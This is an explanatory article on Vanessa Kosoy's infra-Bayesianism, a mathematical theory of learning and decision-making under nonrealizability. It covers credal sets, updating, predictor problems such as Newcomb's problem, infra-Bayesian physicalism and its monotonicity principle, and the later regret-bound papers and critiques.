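# Vanessa Kosoy's 2021 AXRP interview on infra-Bayesianism and what became of its goals

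## What infra-Bayesianism is and what the 2021 interview hoped it would do

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions in a world too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe fully. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel started from imprecise probability, a theory known from mathematical economics, in which a belief can be a range of probabilities instead of a single number. They generalized it and applied it to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that try to maximize reward by acting and observing the results. The first post in their series on infra-Bayesianism appeared on the forum LessWrong on 26 August 2020. Daniel Filan published an interview with Kosoy about the series on 10 March 2021, as episode 5 of AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast.

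Kosoy was then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. She had worked in software engineering for over 15 years and had taken up alignment research about five years before the interview. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which she and Appel posted together (he under the screen name Diffractor), credits Kosoy with almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel with the writing and with fleshing out the proofs. The two had meant only to tidy up her earlier posts on "incomplete models", but the mathematics in those posts did not work, and the replacement took them five months.

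Infra-Bayesianism is part of a larger programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, which Kosoy first set out in 2018. The agenda aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that would let people model an AI design and prove, under stated assumptions, that it is aligned with its users' values. Such a proof would reduce the problem to checking its assumptions. In her status report *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol still fails if someone uses a birthday as a password. She also complains there that people often mistake infra-Bayesianism for the whole agenda. It mainly addresses nonrealizability, one of several gaps in the existing theory of ideal agents.

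### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a set of hypotheses with a probability attached to each, and updates the probabilities as observations come in. The situation is realizable if the true environment is one of the hypotheses and has a probability above zero. In that case, Blackwell and Dubins's merging-of-opinions theorem guarantees that the agent's predictions come to match what actually happens, as long as the agent keeps to one policy. Otherwise the situation is nonrealizable and the guarantee doesn't apply.

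Sometimes this does little harm. Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, imagines an agent that watches coin flips and assumes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the agent gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips in fact alternate strictly between heads and tails, its estimate approaches 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best its hypotheses allow. Gelb then has the flips come in blocks of doubling length (1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, ...), so the share of heads swings between roughly 1/3 and 2/3 forever. At the end of each block, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just been coming up, which won't appear at all in the next block. More data doesn't fix this, and each stretch of error lasts longer than the one before.

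Adding hypotheses does not remove the problem either. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each of them must be simpler than the agent, but the real world contains the agent and much else. Kosoy told Filan that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". One reader of Gelb's essay objected that learning does not always require simulation. Suppose a hidden rule labels each graph with either the size of its largest clique (a set of points all joined to one another) or the size of its largest independent set (points with no joins between them). Both quantities are hard to compute in general, yet a single query about a fully connected graph shows which rule applies. The reply was that the example is valid but contrived, and that nobody can write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description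 of the universe. That seems right for an agent in the open world, but realizability can still be a fair assumption for some narrow tasks.

Learning theory already had classical results on nonrealizable classification and sequential prediction, but much less on reinforcement learning. The best result on Bayesian inference that Diffractor and Kosoy found in the literature assumes an ergodic environment, roughly one that settles into a stable statistical pattern. Kosoy thought this assumption was far too strong, because a physical system settles in that way when it reaches thermodynamic equilibrium, and everything of interest happens before then.

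### Credal sets and the maximin rule

Kosoy's example is an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule that the agent could compute, or perhaps no computable rule at all. An infra-Bayesian agent can represent the hypothesis "the even bits are 0" as the set of all probability distributions that give it probability one. This set leaves the odd bits entirely open. Filan asked why an ordinary Bayesian could not average over the set. Kosoy replied that the average is itself a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about the odd bits, and that the agent gets those predictions wrong.

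A set of this kind is a credal set if it is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and closed, meaning that it contains its limit points. For a single yes-or-no event, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. With the interval Kosoy used in the interview, 0.3 to 0.45, a bet that pays $100 if the event happens has an expected payoff between $30 and $45, and a bet that pays $100 if it doesn't has an expected payoff between $55 and $70. The maximin rule values each option at the bottom of its range and picks the option with the highest value, so the agent values the bets at $30 and $55 and prefers the second. These values add up to $85, although one of the bets is certain to pay $100, whereas under any single probability the two expected payoffs would add up to $100.

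The authors call the imagined adversary who picks the worst distribution Murphy. If nothing in the world is working against the agent, the agent will do better than its maximin value, so the theory's guarantees are lower bounds.

Gelb gives an example in which the same caution protects an agent from a steady loss. Omega, an opponent who predicts very well, asks one of two yes-or-no questions. For each question, yes and no are equally likely to be correct. A player can decline to bet, or bet on an answer and gain $1.10 if right or lose $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, calculates an expected gain of five cents and bets. But he would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time. Otherwise Omega can pick a question he will get wrong, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. To avoid this, he would have to believe that his answers change the facts. Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, has a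 credal set that covers every way Omega might choose the question. Every bet has an expected loss under some distribution in the set, while declining is worth zero under all of them, so she declines.

An infra-Bayesian agent usually has more than one hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a credal set, and the agent holds an ordinary prior over these sets. It values an option by taking the worst case within each set and averaging the results using the prior. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.6 to the interval from 0.3 to 0.45 and probability 0.4 to a rival interval from 0.8 to 1. A $100 bet on the event is then worth 0.6 × $30 + 0.4 × $80 = $50. Equivalently, the agent can merge the two intervals by taking every pair of points, one from each interval, and averaging them with the same weights. This gives the interval from 0.5 to 0.67, and the bet is again worth $50. Kosoy told Filan that if the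 true world lies inside one of the sets, the agent will learn this and exploit it. For the bit sequence, the agent learns to rely on the even bits and never has to model the odd ones.

### Why updating needs more than a credal set

So far the agent has only made plans in advance. Problems arise when it receives information and has to revise its beliefs, as a version of Daniel Ellsberg's three-colour urn shows. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. Bet A pays $100 if the ball is black or yellow, and bet B pays $100 if it is red or yellow.

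The number of black balls, b, can be anything from 0 to 60. Bet A wins on 60 of the 90 balls whatever b is, so it is worth $66.67. Bet B wins on 90 − b balls, which makes it worth $33.33 in the worst case (b = 60), so the agent prefers A.

The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately. The probability of black becomes b/(30 + b), which can be as low as 0, so A is worth nothing. The probability of red becomes 30/(30 + b), which is never below 1/3, so B is still worth $33.33. The agent now prefers B and would pay to abandon its plan, even though it could have planned for the announcement from the start.

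This happens because the update discards the yellow branch. A was safe because fewer black balls meant more yellow ones. The fix is to leave the probabilities of red and black at their original values, 1/3 and b/90, and add a constant for what the yellow branch was worth. Both bets pay $100 on yellow, so the constant is $100 × (60 − b)/90. A is then worth $66.67 whatever b is, and B is again worth $33.33 in the worst case.

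| | Before the announcement | After "not yellow", updating each distribution separately | After "not yellow", with the constant added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A (black or yellow) | $66.67 | $0 | $66.67 |
| Bet B (red or yellow) | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 |

A second step then rescales the values, which does not affect the ranking of the options.

In the urn example, the yellow branch is worth the same under either bet. In general, the value of the corresponding branch depends on what the agent would have done there, as Diffractor and Vanessa show with a fair coin. The agent sees the coin land and then calls "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two environments it is in. In COPY, the agent earns 1 if its call matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it calls. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for calling "tails" and 0 for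 calling "heads".

If the coin lands heads, each call earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the two look equally good judged only by what can still happen. But the best call also depends on what the agent would have called had the coin landed tails. If it would have called "tails", that branch adds a constant 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Calling "heads" now then guarantees an expected reward of 0.25 and calling "tails" guarantees 0.5, so "tails" is the right call. If it would have called "heads", the constants are 0 and 0.25, and "heads" is better because it guarantees 0.25 while "tails" guarantees 0.

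Unlike Bayes' rule, the infra-Bayesian update depends on the agent's utility function and on its policy in situations that did not arise. Kosoy brought this up when Filan asked whether someone who converts to infra-Bayesianism in middle age should apply the maximin rule as if from birth or only from the day of conversion. Kosoy, who had not considered the question before, first answered that the convert should choose as though infra-Bayesian from birth and treat the years before conversion as a constraint. She added that an agent that follows the update rule does this automatically.

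Economists know that an agent that dislikes ambiguity generally has to give up either dynamic consistency (sticking to a plan as information arrives) or consequentialism (caring only about outcomes that are still possible). Kosoy and Appel keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020) reports an experiment that used a variant of the three-colour urn. Most participants who were neutral towards ambiguity satisfied both principles, while most who were averse to it broke at least one.

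### Infradistributions

The object that makes such updates possible is the infradistribution, and it has two equivalent definitions. In the first, it is a closed convex set of pairs (m, c). Here m is a measure, which one can think of as a probability distribution multiplied by some factor, and c is a constant. The factor records how probable the agent's present branch was at the outset, and the constant records the expected value in the branches that did not happen. The value of an option with payoff f(x) in outcome x is

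V(f) = the minimum, over all pairs (m, c) in the set, of Σ m(x) f(x) + c.

The urn example has one pair for each possible b. An ordinary credal set, called a crisp infradistribution, is the special case in which every m sums to one and every c is zero. The full definition also allows measures with negative parts (the "sa-measures" of the 2020 posts), which matter only in intermediate steps. It also enlarges each set by adding pairs that can never be the worst case, so that two sets leading to the same decisions count as the same belief.

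The second definition, which Kosoy finds more elegant, drops the sets and keeps only V. An ordinary probability distribution assigns expected values linearly, so the value of two bets held together is the sum of their separate values. An infradistribution also assigns values to payoffs, but it only has to be monotonic and concave. Monotonic means that a payoff at least as good as another in every outcome never has a lower value. Concave means that an average of two payoffs is worth at least the average of their values. With the interval from 0.3 to 0.45, half a bet on the event together with half a bet against it pays $50 for certain and is worth $50, while the average of the two bets' separate values is only $42.50. Concavity expresses the same aversion to risk as the maximin rule. A standard result, Legendre–Fenchel duality, translates between the two definitions.

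Newcomers can now start with Gelb's five-part introduction from 2025, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, instead of the 2020 posts. Diffractor and Vanessa recommend it in a note they added to those posts, where they also call the old notation obsolete. Gelb mostly uses plain credal sets and introduces the more general objects only in the last part, where decision problems with predictors require them.

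### What Kosoy claimed and what she hoped for

Kosoy gave Filan several reasons why this matters for alignment. She said researchers should understand what learning means when no hypothesis is true, and that any proof of alignment will have to handle that situation. She also said that some other open problems run into the same obstacle, because an agent that reasons about itself, or about someone predicting it, cannot have a complete model of what it is reasoning about. The table lists her aims as of March 2021, starting with those about which she made the strongest claims.

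| Aim | Standing in the interview |
|---|---|
| Learning under nonrealizability | Claimed as achieved at the level of the framework, with definitions and a consistent update rule in place |
| A formal updateless decision theory (UDT), in which the agent follows the policy that looked best before any observation | Claimed as achieved for "a very large class" of problems with predictors, Newcomb's problem among them |
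| Concrete regret bounds, which limit how much reward an agent loses by having to learn | Achieved for some toy settings; a first paper, on bandits (repeated choices with no memory between rounds) or Markov decision processes (choices that also change the agent's situation), was still a plan |
| Results for games between agents | Optimal play in zero-sum games followed trivially; for other games Kosoy had a conjecture and no proof |
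| A link to logic | Basic operations worked out; the hope was for a logic easier to compute with than the classical kind, and she had proved nothing about that |
| Learning about programs and mathematics | An extension in outline, with no theorem cited |
| Embedded agency, the theory of agents that are part of the physical world | A hope, with a research plan |
| Self-reflection and self-improvement | A hope, resting on the argument that these are cases of nonrealizability |
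| Provable alignment | The long-term purpose; she claimed no result |

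## Decision problems with predictors, and agents that are part of the world

Kosoy's boldest claim in the interview was that infra-Bayesianism gives updateless decision theory (UDT) its first full mathematical definition. UDT came out of puzzles in which someone predicts what the agent will do and rewards it based on that prediction. Kosoy regards these puzzles as a special case of nonrealizability.

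### Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either box B alone or both boxes A and B. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if Omega, a perfect predictor, foresaw that the agent would take only B, and is empty otherwise. An agent following causal decision theory considers only what its action causes, so it takes both boxes, because their contents are already fixed. Evidential decision theory treats an action as evidence about the rest of the world, so an agent following it takes only B, because agents who do so get $1,000,000.

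A hypothesis in reinforcement learning describes which observations follow which actions, so it can't directly express that Omega knows what the agent will do. Kosoy's solution is to let Omega make any prediction, but give the agent infinite utility if its action proves the prediction wrong. This rule never conflicts with experience, since a perfect predictor is never wrong, but it excludes wrong predictions from the worst case.

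| | Omega predicted "only B" | Omega predicted "both" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only B | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy never picks a wrong prediction, so the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes only B.

In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent has nothing to gain by paying, so it refuses under both causal and evidential decision theory. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $499,950. A wrong prediction is revealed whenever the coin lands heads, and a 50% chance of infinite utility has infinite expected value.

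| | Omega predicted "pay" | Omega predicted "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's policy is to pay | $499,950 | infinite | $499,950 |
| Agent's policy is to refuse | infinite | $0 | $0 |

The agent still pays after it sees heads, because the infra-Bayesian update keeps track of what the tails branch was worth.

Kosoy told Filan that she had introduced infinite utility as an ad hoc idea. By the time of the interview, she and Appel had found a more natural interpretation, in which a credal set can be empty to represent an event that cannot happen. The minimum over an empty set is infinity, so the values in the tables stay the same, but the hypothesis now rules out wrong predictions.

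### Transparent boxes and pseudocausality

All this works only if wrong predictions can be detected. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees into box B before choosing, and Omega fills B only if it predicts that the agent would take B alone on seeing it full. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both, it leaves B empty, so the agent never sees B full and cannot show that the prediction was wrong. The next table assumes that the agent takes both boxes whenever it finds B empty.

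| On seeing a full box, the agent would | Omega predicts "only B" and fills B | Omega predicts "both" and leaves B empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The two policies tie, so the agent has no reason to adopt the one that a real Omega would reward with a million. This problem does not arise if Omega instead leaves B empty only when it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing B empty. If the agent would take B alone on seeing it empty, showing it an empty box would make Omega's prediction wrong.

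Kosoy and Appel call the dividing line pseudocausality. It requires that what happens not depend on what the agent would do in situations that have probability zero. Kosoy described this as a fairness condition. Any decision theory needs one, because someone can always invent an Omega that punishes one particular kind of agent. She thought pseudocausality might be good enough but was not sure.

She and Appel also found two ways around it. One is to give situations that never arise an infinitesimal probability, which makes the mathematics much more complicated. The other is to add noise. If Omega sometimes fills box B at random, an agent that would take only B will occasionally have the chance to disprove the prediction that it takes both. The agent can also supply the noise itself, by sometimes acting against its own intention. Filan didn't see how this would help an agent standing in front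 of an empty box. Kosoy explained that, in the agent's hypothesis, Omega predicts the intended action, a biased coin occasionally flips it, and Omega then fills the box or leaves it empty based on the result. Learning agents need some random exploration anyway, which might justify the noise, but Kosoy called both fixes "a little hacky" and knew of no deeper reason for adding noise.

### The 2025 formalization

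Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* (December 2025) works out these puzzles in full and replaces infinite utility with missing probability. Outcomes carry losses, and Murphy maximizes expected loss. The outcomes' probabilities may add up to less than one, and the missing part is the probability of a contradiction. Murphy can choose any prediction for Omega, but an action that conflicts with the prediction ends that branch, which then adds no loss, so Murphy gains nothing from it.

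One of the examples is XOR blackmail, where evidential decision theory goes wrong. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay. He sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. An owner who follows evidential decision theory pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. But an owner who pays gets the letter in the 99% of cases without termites, and loses an average of $10,990, including termite damage. An owner who refuses loses an average of $10,000, all from termites.

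Murphy cannot change this ranking by choosing a wrong prediction. If the owner refuses and Murphy chooses the prediction "pay", the letter arrives in 99% of cases. The refusal contradicts the prediction in those cases, so their probability vanishes. The 1% chance of termites remains, so the expected loss is still $10,000. If the owner pays and Murphy chooses the prediction "refuse", the cases with termites vanish and no loss remains. The infra-Bayesian owner therefore refuses.

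The noise repair is weaker with missing probability than with infinite utility, where any chance of exposing a wrong prediction is enough. In Gelb's version, noise makes no difference in a single round of transparent Newcomb, and the two policies still tie. But each further round is another chance to expose the error, so over enough rounds, taking only B from a full box becomes the best policy. If noise fills the box with probability ε, a prediction that is wrong every time goes unexposed for n rounds with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1%, this probability is 37% after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500.

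Gelb also defines pseudocausality precisely. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy π that acts as π* does in every history π can lead to is also optimal. Transparent Newcomb does not meet this condition. An agent that always takes both boxes will always find box B empty, and in that case it acts exactly as the policy "take only B if it is full, both if it is empty" would. Yet the agent earns $1,000, while that policy earns a million.

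For every problem that satisfies the condition, Gelb proves that a policy that is optimal for the infra-Bayesian model is also optimal for the real problem, in the limit where the agent cares about distant rounds as much as near ones. This gives Kosoy's 2021 claim more support, but it assumes that the puzzle repeats and that the agent's hypotheses include the right model. Under these assumptions, Newcomb's problem is a weak test because, as Gelb points out, the model is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which taking one box pays a million, and an ordinary learner could discover this by trying both options. Counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail are better tests, because no single classical theory gets all three problems right. Functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, gives the best answer in all of Gelb's examples, including transparent Newcomb. Gelb claims that the infra-Bayesian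 version has the advantage of being precise enough to run as code in an agent that learns.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy applies the same construction to games between exact copies of an agent. Each copy can treat the others as Omega, since they follow whatever policy it chooses. Murphy has to predict what the agent would do in every role before chance assigns the roles, which keeps the problem pseudocausal. The best policy maximizes a weighted average of the payoffs in all the roles, so the copies cooperate. Kosoy hopes to extend this to agents that are similar but not identical, but she only suggests toy models to try.

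In the same report, Kosoy singles out two products of the theory that she doesn't see how to get from rival approaches to nonrealizability: the result on predictors, and infra-Bayesian physicalism. One rival approach is to try to show that an agent does nearly as well as its closest hypothesis allows. Another is to seek stronger guarantees from priors that favour simple hypotheses.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

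Kosoy and Appel turned to embedded agency with infra-Bayesian physicalism, which they published on 30 November 2021, according to LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*. Filan interviewed Kosoy a second time to discuss it, in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

The theory drops the usual picture of an agent as separate from the world, sending it actions and receiving observations. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) gives an example of the problem with this picture. The usual kind of agent considers a hypothesis simple if it is easy to state in terms of the agent's own observations. "If all the pixels in my camera turn the same colour, a constant of nature will double" is then fairly simple, so the agent takes it far too seriously. Stated in terms of the laws of physics, the hypothesis is extremely complicated, because it has to describe the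 camera. Such an agent also gets its reward from what it observes, whereas people want an AI to care about others whether or not it is watching them.

A physicalist agent starts from computations, such as 7 × 9 or the output of its own source code for a given input. Ogren uses the term "computational universe" for a set of answers to all the relevant computations. Most of these universes contain wrong answers, and the agent doesn't know which one is right. A hypothesis consists of a set of possible physical states and an infra-Bayesian belief about how those states relate to the answers. Different hypotheses can describe the physical world in entirely different terms.

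The next step, the bridge transform, determines which computations the physical world runs. Roughly, the world runs a computation if something physical depends on the answer. Suppose nobody ever multiplies 7 by 9, in their head or on a calculator, and nobody arranges 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. Then the physical world would be the same if the answer were 42, so it doesn't run that computation.

Imagine a program that outputs 0 or 1 and a world that consists of one lamp. One hypothesis is that the lamp is on if the output is 1 and off if it is 0. Suppose the output is 1 and the lamp is on. If we change the output to 0 but leave the lamp on, we get a combination that this hypothesis forbids, so the lamp depends on the program and the world must be running it. A rival hypothesis is that the lamp is on whatever the output is. It permits the changed combination, so the world need not be running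 the program. The bridge transform applies this test to every possible change of output.

The agent locates itself in the same way. Its source code is one of the programs, it exists wherever the world runs that code, and the code's inputs there are its observations. It needs no extra rule to identify itself with a particular physical object. Its utility depends on which computations run and what they output. All physicalist agents therefore have values about the same things, which makes it easy to define what it means for two of them to share values.

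Ordinary probability is not enough for this, because the test works only if the agent leaves the program's output open. A single probability distribution gives each output definite odds. Changing one output into another alters those odds, so under the test nearly every program counts as running, whatever the world is like. A credal set that contains all possible odds avoids this problem. The agent must leave its own future actions open in the same way, or it could not consistently consider doing something else.

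In 2021, Kosoy and Appel proved the basic mathematical properties of these objects but did not prove any regret bounds. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later used the theory to interpret quantum mechanics, but described the theory as "still somewhat tentative".

### The monotonicity principle

If the lamp is on regardless of what the program outputs, the 2021 bridge transform allows both that the program is running and that it is not. Murphy picks whichever is worse for the agent. An agent that dislikes the program must therefore assume that it is already running somewhere, and gains nothing by not running it. This leads to the monotonicity principle, under which the agent can never prefer that fewer computations run. The destruction of the universe is then always the worst possible outcome, and creating another world never makes things worse, however miserable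 its inhabitants.

Kosoy reviewed the theory about a year after publishing it. She had worked mostly on bandits and made little progress on the theory's open problems, but she had found no new faults. She considered monotonicity the strongest objection because it seems to contradict human preferences, and every solution she knew meant accepting something philosophically strange. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she calls monotonicity "a bizarre constraint on values".

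In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023), David Matolcsi argued that the problem goes beyond physicalism. He assumes that when perfect copies of a person are tortured in exactly the same way, the harm grows more slowly than the number of copies. Suppose an agent can create a person and torture them for a hundred years in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. The agent assumes the worst about everything it has not observed, such as the insides of quarks, so it assumes that countless copies of this person are already suffering there and that one more makes almost no difference. In the worst case, no hidden copies of the child are enjoying the ice cream, so the ice cream counts in full and the agent accepts the deal.

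Someone, apparently Kosoy, replied in the comments that this follows only if the agent's hypotheses allow anything to be running anywhere. Physicalism includes that assumption because it gives hypotheses natural mathematical properties when the agent refines its description of the world, and it is not yet clear whether the assumption is necessary. The reply narrows Matolcsi's claim, but an agent cannot learn by looking that unobservable places are free of torture, so its hypotheses would have to rule out torture there from the start. Matolcsi mentions another way out, letting the badness grow in proportion to the number of copies. But physicalism would then need reworking, since it treats an experience that happens twice as no different from one that happens once.

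In April 2025, Ogren removed the monotonicity requirement by changing the bridge transform. The 2021 version, which Ogren calls liberal, keeps every possibility that passes the test. The new, conservative version starts from only the possibilities in which the world runs no more computations than necessary. If the lamp is on regardless of what the program outputs, the program now counts as not running. Ogren proves that the new version always produces a valid hypothesis about computations, and that applying it a second time changes nothing.

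A physicalist agent can now prefer that a computation not run. This makes possible one benefit that Ogren claims for physicalism, that the agent can use rough estimates to avoid simulating a suffering person in detail. A monotonic agent would have no reason to avoid this. But the change does not obviously answer Matolcsi. The quark example depends on the agent not knowing what unobserved places physically contain, and Murphy can still fill those places with suffering if the agent's hypotheses leave their contents open.

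### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy's most ambitious use of physicalism is Physicalist Superimitation, an alignment protocol that she first called PreDCA. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes it informally. The AI is meant to work out what its user wants and then pursue it better than the user could. For each hypothesis about the world, it would go through these steps:

1. Find all the agents. The bridge transform gives the programs that the world runs, and a measure of agency picks out the agents among them.
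2. Find the user, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
3. Infer the user's utility function from the user's program.

The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, using for each hypothesis the utility function of the user it found there.

The measure of agency scores a program by how well it pursues some goal, with a penalty for goals that take long to describe. Without the penalty, any behaviour would count as perfect pursuit of the goal of behaving exactly that way. To show how the AI could identify the user, Kosoy imagines it being switched on in a room with them. The user reads the AI's output and the AI watches the user through a camera, which creates a short loop of cause and effect that the AI shares with no other agent. The AI imitates the user only as they were before it began to influence them, so it has no incentive to change what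 they want.

Kosoy argues that only this protocol comes with a plausible account of how to prevent an AI from adopting hypotheses that its user would reject and that lead it to catastrophic actions. She hopes to prove that the AI would maximize the user's utility as judged by the user's own beliefs. So far she has only a rough outline of why such a proof might be possible, and no practical algorithm. The work on the measure of agency is also mostly a list of open questions. For instance, Kosoy conjectured that the behaviour of an ideal agent essentially determines its utility function. According to a later note in the report, the conjecture is false as stated, but other versions might hold.

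Another open question is whether the protocol should treat humans as physicalist agents. If it does, either human values must obey the monotonicity principle after all, or the theory must do without it, as Ogren's version now does. If it doesn't, the AI needs either a way to translate the user's values into physicalist ones or a new framework that gives the user a privileged place in the world. Kosoy had only an early sketch of such a framework in 2023.

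## Learning guarantees and the papers that supplied them

Kosoy told Filan in 2021 that she planned to publish regret bounds for bandits and Markov decision processes (MDPs). The bounds for bandits appeared three years later in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), her master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) followed a year later and covers a much wider class of problems, including MDPs that restart after a fixed number of steps.

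### Regret against the maximin value

Regret is the reward an agent would have been guaranteed had it known the right hypothesis, minus the reward it got. A regret bound limits how fast regret grows with the number of rounds, T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round goes to zero, which is what it means for the agent to have learned.

In the infra-Bayesian version, a hypothesis M gives each arm a its own credal set. Write f_M(a) for the arm's expected reward in the worst case within that set. The regret is then

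Regret = T × (the highest f_M(a) of any arm) − (the agent's expected total reward),

computed for the worst environment that M allows. Nature can pick a different distribution from the credal set in every round, and its pick can depend on everything that has happened so far.

Suppose arm A always pays 40 cents, and a hypothesis specifies only that arm B pays between 20 cents and $1 on average. The maximin value is 40 cents. If B in fact pays 90 cents every time, an agent that only pulls A has no maximin regret, although it earns 50 cents a round less than it could. The usual measure for adversarial problems compares the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight, so by that measure its regret is 50 cents a round. Maximin regret is never larger than regret by the usual measure, because the maximin arm is itself a fixed action and earns at least its guaranteed value.

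The target becomes more demanding as the agent gets better hypotheses. If the agent also considers the hypothesis "B pays at least 80 cents", both hypotheses are true, and low regret under the second requires it to earn about 80 cents a round. Appel and Kosoy make the general point that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis earns, on average, at least about as much as the most optimistic true hypothesis guarantees.

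The weaker target, maximin regret, is unnecessary for bandits with few arms. Known algorithms for adversarial bandits keep regret against the best fixed arm to the order of √(KT) for K arms over T rounds, the same rate as when each arm's rewards follow a fixed distribution. For MDPs, Tian and colleagues' 2020 study of learning in games found a family of problems in which regret against the best fixed policy must grow exponentially with episode length. Maximin regret avoids this exponential growth.

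### Matolcsi's two assessments

In February 2023, before either paper was out, David Matolcsi published a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism. He had just spent three and a half months studying it on a fellowship with Kosoy as his mentor. He found many definitions and much theory-building, but very few theorems showing that an infra-Bayesian agent has a desirable property that a classical one lacks. Problems with predictors were the main exception. The theory did not address traps, irreversible mistakes that an agent can learn about only by making them, or offer a prior that an agent could feasibly compute with. Matolcsi thought this was a respectable output for two people working on hard problems for a few years, but he advised newcomers to try an approach of their own first.

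Matolcsi also doubted that the first dangerous AI systems would resemble any ideal agent closely enough for the theory to apply. Napoleon had goals and revised his beliefs, he wrote, but understanding how Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents differ would hardly have helped British generals predict him. Proving a regret bound can't resolve this objection, because the objection is about whether the theory studies the right kind of agent.

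The more technical companion piece, Matolcsi (2023), *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, proves that an agent can learn any class of infra-Bayesian bandits in the long run by playing the arm with the best average so far and exploring less and less often. Kosoy had proved a similar result for environments with finitely many hidden states, provided the agent can always get from any state to any other. Matolcsi asked how such an agent behaves when its hypotheses do not fully describe the world, and he judged the provable guarantees about this "pretty weak".

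In one of his examples, an agent sees a bit in each round and picks action X or Y, neither of which affects the bits. Suppose the agent loses 3 points whenever it sees a 1, and 1 more whenever it plays Y, which gains it nothing. A foolish policy plays Y as long as the bits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and plays X forever once they deviate. If all the agent's hypotheses are ordinary bandits, this policy has low regret under each of them, because random bits soon break the pattern. But in a world where the bits really do alternate, it plays Y forever.

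Replacing the bandits with infra-Bayesian ones does not help. If Murphy can choose the bits freely, alternating them gives the agent an average loss of 2.5 a round, 1.5 from the bits and 1 from playing Y. Showing a 1 every time gives it a loss of 3 a round, so the worst case never involves the alternating pattern, and the foolish policy still has low regret.

The infra-Bayesian agent does better in the next example. Here the bit is 1 in every round whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1), and the foolish policy plays Y for as long as this pattern holds. No classical hypothesis with finitely many states predicts the pattern, so classical regret bounds again permit the policy. But a simple infra-Bayesian hypothesis captures most of it, namely that the bit is 0 in every round divisible by 4 or 9 and can be anything in the others. Under this hypothesis,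 Murphy can show a 1 in two thirds of the rounds, so a sensible agent loses an average of 2 a round. The square-free pattern has a 1 in about 61% of rounds, so the foolish policy loses about 1.82 a round from the bits and 1 from playing Y, or 2.82 in total. Its regret is therefore about 0.82 a round and never shrinks, so an agent that learns this partial description of the pattern cannot follow the policy. Matolcsi called this a promising direction, but nobody knows how many such partial descriptions an agent would need in the real world.

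He also pointed out that classical theory handles Kosoy's example of a sequence whose even-numbered bits are all 0 better than one might expect. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian method whose prior favours sequences that short programs can generate, learns to predict the even bits. The method is uncomputable, and the proof does not cover even bits that are 0 only with some fixed probability. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy lists both the random case and versions of the prior with limited computation as open research directions.

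Matolcsi illustrates one complaint with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. The agent expects the worst from everything it cannot model. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. This good luck leaves it better off than its hypotheses guarantee, so it can touch the stove and still have no regret. One proposed remedy was to add hypotheses that limit the average harm from unmodelled events. But a limit over any fixed period fails if runs of bad luck keep getting longer, and testing a limit on the lifetime average would take much of the agent's life.

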